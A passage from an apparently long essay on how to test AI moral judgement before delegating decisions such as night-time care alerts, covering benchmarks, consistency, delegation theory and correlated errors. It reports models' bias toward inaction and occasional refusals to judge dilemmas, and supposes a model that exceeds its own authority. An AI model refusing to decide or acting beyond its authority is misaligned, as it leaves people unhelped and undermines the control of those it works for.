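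Many cases, however, are not contested. If a woman once asked the system not to ring anyone but is now screaming for help, nobody thinks it should ignore her. Suppose a panel listens to recordings of 1,000 nights and nearly everyone agrees about 700 of them. If the software gets 14 of those 700 wrong and the nurses get 35 wrong, the company has good evidence that the software makes fewer plain mistakes. But it can't score the other 300 nights, where moral judgement matters most, because the panel disagrees about them. For such cases, researchers have used four substitutes for an answer key: agreement with ordinary people, agreement with experts, consistency when the wording changes, and the quality of the reasoning.

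### Agreement with ordinary people

Snoswell and colleagues found that 52 of the 69 papers compared models' answers with a reference standard, which in many cases came from people recruited online. A single agreement score can hide the fact that a model makes the same choice as most people but does so far more consistently. *Large-scale moral machine experiment on large language models* (2025) gave models the choices from the Moral Machine, an online survey in which a driverless car must hit one group of people or another. People's preference for sparing those who were obeying the law had a strength of 0.4, on a scale where 0 means no preference and 1 means always sparing them. For most of OpenAI's GPT-4o models it was 0.8. When one group is obeying the law and the other is breaking it, people therefore spare the law-breakers about 30% of the time and these models about 10%.

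People's disagreements with one another also limit how well a machine can agree with them. Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues (2025), in *Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?*, interviewed 20 Americans about who should get a donated kidney. All 20 considered the same two difficult pairs of patients, and they split 14 to 6 over one pair and 12 to 8 over the other. A machine that gave the majority's answer both times would agree with them 65% of the time on average, the most that any single pair of answers could achieve. Four participants changed their opinions during the interview and six were unsure of some judgements, so it is unclear which of their answers a machine should copy.

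Programs that learn people's moral preferences often assume that each feature of a patient counts in proportion to its size, but half of the participants used thresholds or other rules that don't fit this assumption. Some cared whether a patient had any dependants, but not how many. Others thought time on the waiting list mattered mainly after about five years, because they had heard that people on dialysis live five to ten years on average. A proportional model would give every extra year of waiting the same weight, so it might match these participants' answers in most cases but fail when a patient is running out of time.

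The sample is too small to say how common these habits are, but Keswani and colleagues have identified a way in which a machine can agree with people without deciding as they do. Of their participants, 13 thought AI could be useful in allocating kidneys, but 17 wanted it used carefully, with a lot of human oversight.

If a machine's moral judgements agree with those of ordinary people, a company can expect it to rarely shock the public, and can justify using it where people are too slow or expensive. But testing for agreement can't show that the machine judges better than people do, because every departure from their answers counts as a mistake.

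### Agreement with experts

In the best-known comparison with an expert, Danica Dillion and colleagues asked GPT-4o, a model from 2024, for advice on 50 dilemmas that readers had sent to The Ethicist, a *New York Times* column by the philosopher Kwame Anthony Appiah. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-4o outperforms human experts in moral reasoning, study finds*, 900 people rated the model's advice as more morally correct, trustworthy, thoughtful and accurate than Appiah's. The ratings for nuance did not differ significantly.

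The study measured which advice members of the public preferred, not whether GPT-4o agreed with Appiah or which of them was right. People can sometimes recognise good advice they couldn't write themselves, so their ratings are some evidence of quality. But style also affects ratings. *Stylistic Language Drives Perceived Moral Superiority of LLMs* argues that style explains the high marks GPT-4 received in an earlier experiment that compared its answers with those of university students.

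*Advice quality and source disclosure shape trust in AI-generated ethical advice* (2026) describes a 2023 pilot study in which the researchers tried to reduce this effect by giving GPT-4 a sample of Appiah's writing to imitate. People with experience of ethical decisions then compared the usefulness of its advice with his on 20 dilemmas. Scientific American reports another comparison with Appiah that found no significant difference. It also quotes the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, who thinks people should be cautious about such results because the questions are so difficult.

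Directly measuring agreement with an expert has a different weakness, which is that experts disagree with each other. MedEthEx, the Andersons' program for medical dilemmas, learned from one ethicist's answers. *Moral disagreement and the limits of AI value alignment* points out that it could not learn from two trainers who disagreed, so at best it predicted what its own trainer would say. If the care software agreed with a particular ethicist in 95% of cases, the company could use it wherever it would have been willing to rely on her advice, including at night when she was unavailable. But if another good ethicist agreed with her in only 80% of cases, the software would give her answer in most of the cases where the two disagreed.

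An advice columnist works from a letter whose writer has already picked out what seems to matter, and the writer decides what to do with the reply. A machine's high marks for this kind of advice are therefore a much stronger reason to consult it than to let it act.

### Consistency across rewordings

Testers can check a system's consistency without knowing the right answers. If two questions describe the same night and the system recommends ringing the daughter in only one of its replies, at least one recommendation must be wrong, provided there is a right one. Suppose it recommends ringing in 30% of cases when asked "Should I ring?" and in 60% of the same cases when asked "Should I hold off?" Its recommendation must have changed in at least 30% of cases. One of the two answers in each of these cases is wrong, so at least 15% of all its answers are wrong. Even if both choices were reasonable,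 nobody would want the decision to depend on how an engineer phrased the question.

Language models have often done badly on such tests. Oh and Demberg (2025), in *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements*, found that relabelling two options from "Case 1" and "Case 2" to "(A)" and "(B)" could change a model's moral judgement. They concluded that earlier findings about models' moral views were unreliable.

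*Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making* (Cheung, Maier and Lieder, 2025) compared people with GPT-4 Turbo, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 and Llama 3.1, all models from 2023 or 2024, in several studies. In the first, 285 Americans and the models considered 22 realistic problems. *New research reveals hidden biases in AI's moral advice* (Dolan, 2025) reports that 13 were moral dilemmas, such as whether to report wrongdoing, and nine set self-interest against the common good, such as whether to save water in a drought. The models were more altruistic than people, but in the moral dilemmas they showed a stronger *omission bias*, a preference for doing nothing.

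The second study, with 474 people, tested different wordings of the same dilemma. Most models leaned towards answering "no", so reversing the question could reverse their advice. A third study, with 491 people, found both biases again in everyday conflicts adapted from Reddit. 404 Media's *Fine-Tuning LLMs For ‘Good’ Behavior Makes Them More Likely To Say No* reports that the difference between "yes" and "no" wordings was 4.6 percentage points for people and between 9.8 and 33.7 for the four models. In questions about helping others, people chose the altruistic option about half the time, whether or not it required them to act. The models also chose it about half the time when it required action, but 99.25% of the time when it meant carrying on as before.

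A care system with this bias could be dangerous, because doing nothing usually means leaving the woman where she is. Refusing to decide would have the same effect. In *Comparing AI and human moral reasoning* (2026), ChatGPT and Anthropic's Sonnet occasionally declined to judge a dilemma until the researchers told them to pick an option, but nobody would give the care system that instruction at night in the flat.

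Cheung and colleagues also compared three versions of Llama to find the source of the biases. They found the biases in the chatbot version, but not in the version Meta had not yet trained to be a chatbot or in one that other researchers had trained on data from psychology experiments. Developers therefore seem to have introduced the biases while trying to make the model behave well, and may be able to remove them. The companies have replaced all four models, so a buyer would need to repeat the tests on the system it was offered.

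Inconsistency is a good reason not to delegate to a machine, but consistency does not prove much, because a machine may be consistently wrong. A timer that rings after sixty minutes without movement is consistent, and so is a program that never rings anybody. *LLMs displaying less cognitive bias are not necessarily better decision makers* (Dentella, Marelli and Rinaldi, 2026) makes a similar point about cognitive biases in general.

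### Quality of reasoning

*MoReBench* (2025) assesses language models much as examiners mark philosophy essays, where two students can get high marks for opposite conclusions if both argue well. It contains 1,000 scenarios and more than 23,000 criteria for what a good answer should include or avoid. For the woman in the bathroom, a test of this kind might give a model marks for considering her refusal, recognising that slurred speech can be a sign of a stroke, and proposing a simple question to check whether she is confused. It might deduct marks for planning to tell her falsely that nobody has been called. A model could get full marks whether it decided to ring for help or to wait.

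When the benchmark appeared in October 2025, larger models did not reliably reason better about its scenarios, and results in mathematics, programming and science did not predict results in moral reasoning. The care company therefore can't assume that a system judges moral questions well because it programs extremely well. It should also ask which moral test the supplier used, since MINT Lab's *Language Model Moral Competence* notes that benchmarks use different definitions of moral competence and so lead to different conclusions.

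A more serious problem is that the reasons a model gives may have little to do with how it reached its decision. Moor's proposal to test machines by their justifications had the same weakness. Snoswell and colleagues found that 27 of the 69 papers assessed the quality of models' reasoning, but none investigated whether the decisions were really based on the stated reasons.

*A roadmap for evaluating moral competence in large language models*, published in *Nature* in 2026, distinguishes moral performance, which is producing morally appropriate outputs, from moral competence, which is producing them on the basis of morally relevant considerations. According to UAB, the American university where one of the authors works, the paper argues that current tests do not prove competence, and that competence would probably be the best evidence that a model will perform reliably at scale, for example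 if it had to allocate organs.

The difference matters when circumstances change. Suppose the software rings whenever the woman sounds confused, and a panel approves of every decision. The software may be detecting her confusion or only the long pauses in her speech. Testers could check by lengthening the pauses in a recording where she makes sense and shortening them in one where she is confused. If the software rings in the first case and waits in the second, it was probably responding to the pauses, and its earlier success was partly luck.

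Most tests also don't measure whether a model can notice what matters. The care software has to do this when it picks out one slurred word among hours of television, running water and coughing. Almost all the papers in the survey presented cases with the relevant facts already picked out, which Snoswell and colleagues compare to doing 99% of the work for the model and then marking the last 1%. Only three papers tested whether a model could identify that it needed more information.

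Good reasoning is most useful when the software acts as an adviser, because a nurse can examine its argument before she acts on it. A company that wants to delegate the decision to the software also needs evidence that the argument determines what the software does.

### Good verdicts and dependable conduct

Snoswell and colleagues write in their survey that language models' grasp of moral concepts far exceeds their moral behaviour. Only two of the papers it covered placed models in interactive situations where one choice led to another. Most of the tests would therefore miss a model that could explain very well why people shouldn't exceed their authority but still exceeded its own.

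Bad conduct can also be too rare for a short test to reveal. If the care software did something unauthorised once in every 10,000 alerts, a trial with 1,000 alerts would miss it about nine times out of ten. Yet at 150 alerts a night, it would happen about five times a year. To have a 95% chance of seeing it at least once, the company would need to watch about 30,000 alerts, which would take 200 nights.

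The company could collect this evidence in stages. At first the software could run alongside the nurses without acting, and record what it would have done. This would test it on real sounds from the flats at no risk to residents, but would not show how it behaves once it controls the telephone. The company could next let it act on minor alerts, such as a front door left open, and give it more serious ones only if it did well. Machines that make contested moral decisions don't yet have a public record comparable to that of driverless taxis.

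### Values, accuracy and reach

After this testing, the company may find that the software is accurate but not perfect, and that its priorities differ slightly from the residents'. Herrmann, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment*, propose deciding whether to delegate to such a system based on three properties: how closely its values match those of the person delegating, how accurate its beliefs are, and its *reach*, meaning the options and problems available to it. The values need not match perfectly. For example, people hire financial advisers who charge more than they would like, because the advisers invest better than their clients could.

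The framework compares two decision-makers by taking the average loss from each one's wrong decisions and subtracting the average gain from its right ones, so a lower score is better. In one of the paper's examples, Alice and Bob differ only in which boxes they can reach. Each box contains an unknown sum of money, which can be negative, and its possible payoffs are equally likely. Alice can reach three boxes, while Bob can reach the same three and two more. They have the same values and beliefs, and both open a box if its average payoff is at least zero.

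| Box | Possible payoffs | Average payoff | Decision | Loss | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −6, 3, 9 | 2.00 | Open | 2.00 | 4.00 |
| 2 | −8, −4, 12 | 0.00 | Open | 4.00 | 4.00 |
| 3 | −10, 2, 3 | −1.67 | Leave | 1.67 | 0.00 |
| 4 (Bob only) | 1, 2, 3, 4 | 2.50 | Open | 0.00 | 2.50 |
| 5 (Bob only) | 5, 5, 5 | 5.00 | Open | 0.00 | 5.00 |

Opening the first box loses 6 one time in three, an average loss of 2, and otherwise gains 3 or 9, an average gain of 4. Leaving the third box counts as a loss of 1.67 because opening it would sometimes have produced a gain. Each person is equally likely to face any box within reach. The score is the average loss minus the average gain. Alice's is 2.56 − 2.67 = −0.11, and Bob's is 1.53 − 3.10 = −1.57.

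Alice should therefore let Bob decide, although he is no wiser than she is. She would earn an average of 0.67 per box by deciding herself and 1.90, before any fee, by letting him decide. She should therefore delegate even if he charges her, which gives them slightly different interests, as long as his fee is below 1.23 per box.

The care software's reach is great because it can listen in four hundred flats at once. Herrmann and colleagues warn that reach can also make delegation worse by giving the agent access to worse options. For example, if Bob could also reach a sixth box worth −20, and opened it whenever he made a mistake, his average would fall from 1.90 to −1.75, and Alice should decide for herself. The company could keep its software from reaching such harmful options by, for instance, not connecting it to the residents' prescriptions.

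The paper also proves that people need far more trust to delegate every decision than to delegate one kind. To delegate every decision, a person must be ready to adopt the agent's expectations completely, and its values must match hers almost perfectly. Delegating only bets on rain, for example, requires much less. Suppose Alice thinks rain is as likely as not, while a forecaster always says 60% when it is going to rain and 40% when it isn't. Although the forecaster is much too cautious, Alice can never expect to do worse by letting it decide her bets on rain than by deciding them without the forecast. This result is much more encouraging for a company that wants to delegate its night-time alerts than for Bentham's Bulldog, who wants society to delegate most of its high-stakes decisions.

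The proofs assume an agent with stable beliefs and preferences. If a model's advice changes with the wording of the question, nobody can say how closely its values match the residents'. Herrmann and colleagues accept that real AI systems often don't fit the assumption and offer their results as a benchmark. They also suggest that people could learn by trial and error when to delegate, though this becomes less suitable as the stakes rise.

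### When every copy makes the same mistake

*Correlated error* is the tendency of copies of one system, or of similar systems, to be wrong about the same cases, which an error rate doesn't measure. Suppose that on one hot night a thousand residents of a city show the same ambiguous signs of illness, and the right decision is to call for help. If a thousand nurses decide independently and each errs 10% of the time, they will miss about 100 residents, and usually between 80 and 120. If the city instead relies on a thousand copies of one model that errs in 5% of such situations, the copies will probably miss nobody, but there is a 5% risk that they will miss all 1,000. On average they miss 50, half as many as the nurses.

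The model would be the better choice if every mistake did the same harm. But suppose ambulance crews can reach 150 overlooked residents soon after dawn, who suffer 1 unit of harm each, and any others wait until the afternoon and suffer 10 each. The nurses then cause about 100 units of harm. The model causes 8,650 units when it fails and none when it doesn't, an average of about 433. The model therefore does more than four times as much harm as the nurses on average, even though it makes half as many mistakes.

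Real cases are less extreme. Nurses share training and prejudices, so their mistakes are not fully independent, and copies of a model don't always give the same answer, because each flat sounds a little different. A shared mistake is easier to correct, since one update can repair every copy, but it may be harder to notice. If 900 nurses call for help and 100 don't, a supervisor can tell from the disagreement that the case is difficult. The thousand copies provide no such sign, because they give the same answer even when it is wrong.

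The city could buy from several suppliers. If ten different systems each looked after 100 residents, with the same 5% error rate and independent mistakes, the average harm would fall from 433 units to about 100, the same as for the nurses. But different models' mistakes are not fully independent. Elliot Kim and colleagues (2025) studied more than 350 models in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*. On one set of questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. If a question has three wrong options, chance would produce about 33%. The errors of larger and more accurate models were highly correlated even when different companies had built them.

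Models seem to share leanings on moral questions as well as non-moral ones. Cheung and colleagues found omission bias in models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta. In *The Morality of Probability*, O'Doherty, Weinrauch and colleagues (2025) gave six models 18 dilemmas, and all six rated outcomes based on care and virtue highest and libertarian ones low. Xu, Zhu and Yan found more variety in 50,400 trials with nine models. All nine were biased when the people in a dilemma differed in legally protected characteristics, but the models' preferences differed.

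Using a system from a second supplier therefore offers some protection, but less than its error rate suggests. If two systems each err 5% of the time and their mistakes are independent, both are wrong in 0.25% of cases. If the second is wrong in half of the cases where the first is, both are wrong in 2.5% of cases, ten times as many. Shared errors also weaken Bentham's Bulldog's proposal to guard against a seizure of power by requiring the leading models to agree on a plan, since models with similar training may approve the same bad plan.

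Networking strengthens both the case for delegation and this objection to it. In the harbour, Marta's reason to delegate grew as more boats became automated, because the machines could share their planned courses. If machines of the same make do this best, each skipper has a reason to buy the system that most of the others use. But then a single fault affects more boats, and errors can spread through the connections between them. If one boat misreads a buoy and reports the wrong position, its neighbours may steer by the report. Marta can do little about this alone, because a less common system would make her own encounters more dangerous while removing only one boat from a possible disaster involving thousands. The harbour could therefore come to depend on one system even if every skipper took due care.

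The harbour authority is better placed to prevent this, and could limit the share of boats that any one system steers. Suppose encounters between two machines of the same make cause 1 harm per million, encounters between different makes cause 2, and ten makes have equal shares of the harbour. The overall rate would be 1.9, still far below the 10 between human skippers. Common radio signals would reduce it further by letting boats with different software announce their courses to one another. The boats would still need a common rule about which of them gives way, and if that rule were unfair to the man with the head injury, all ten systems would treat him unfairly in the same way.
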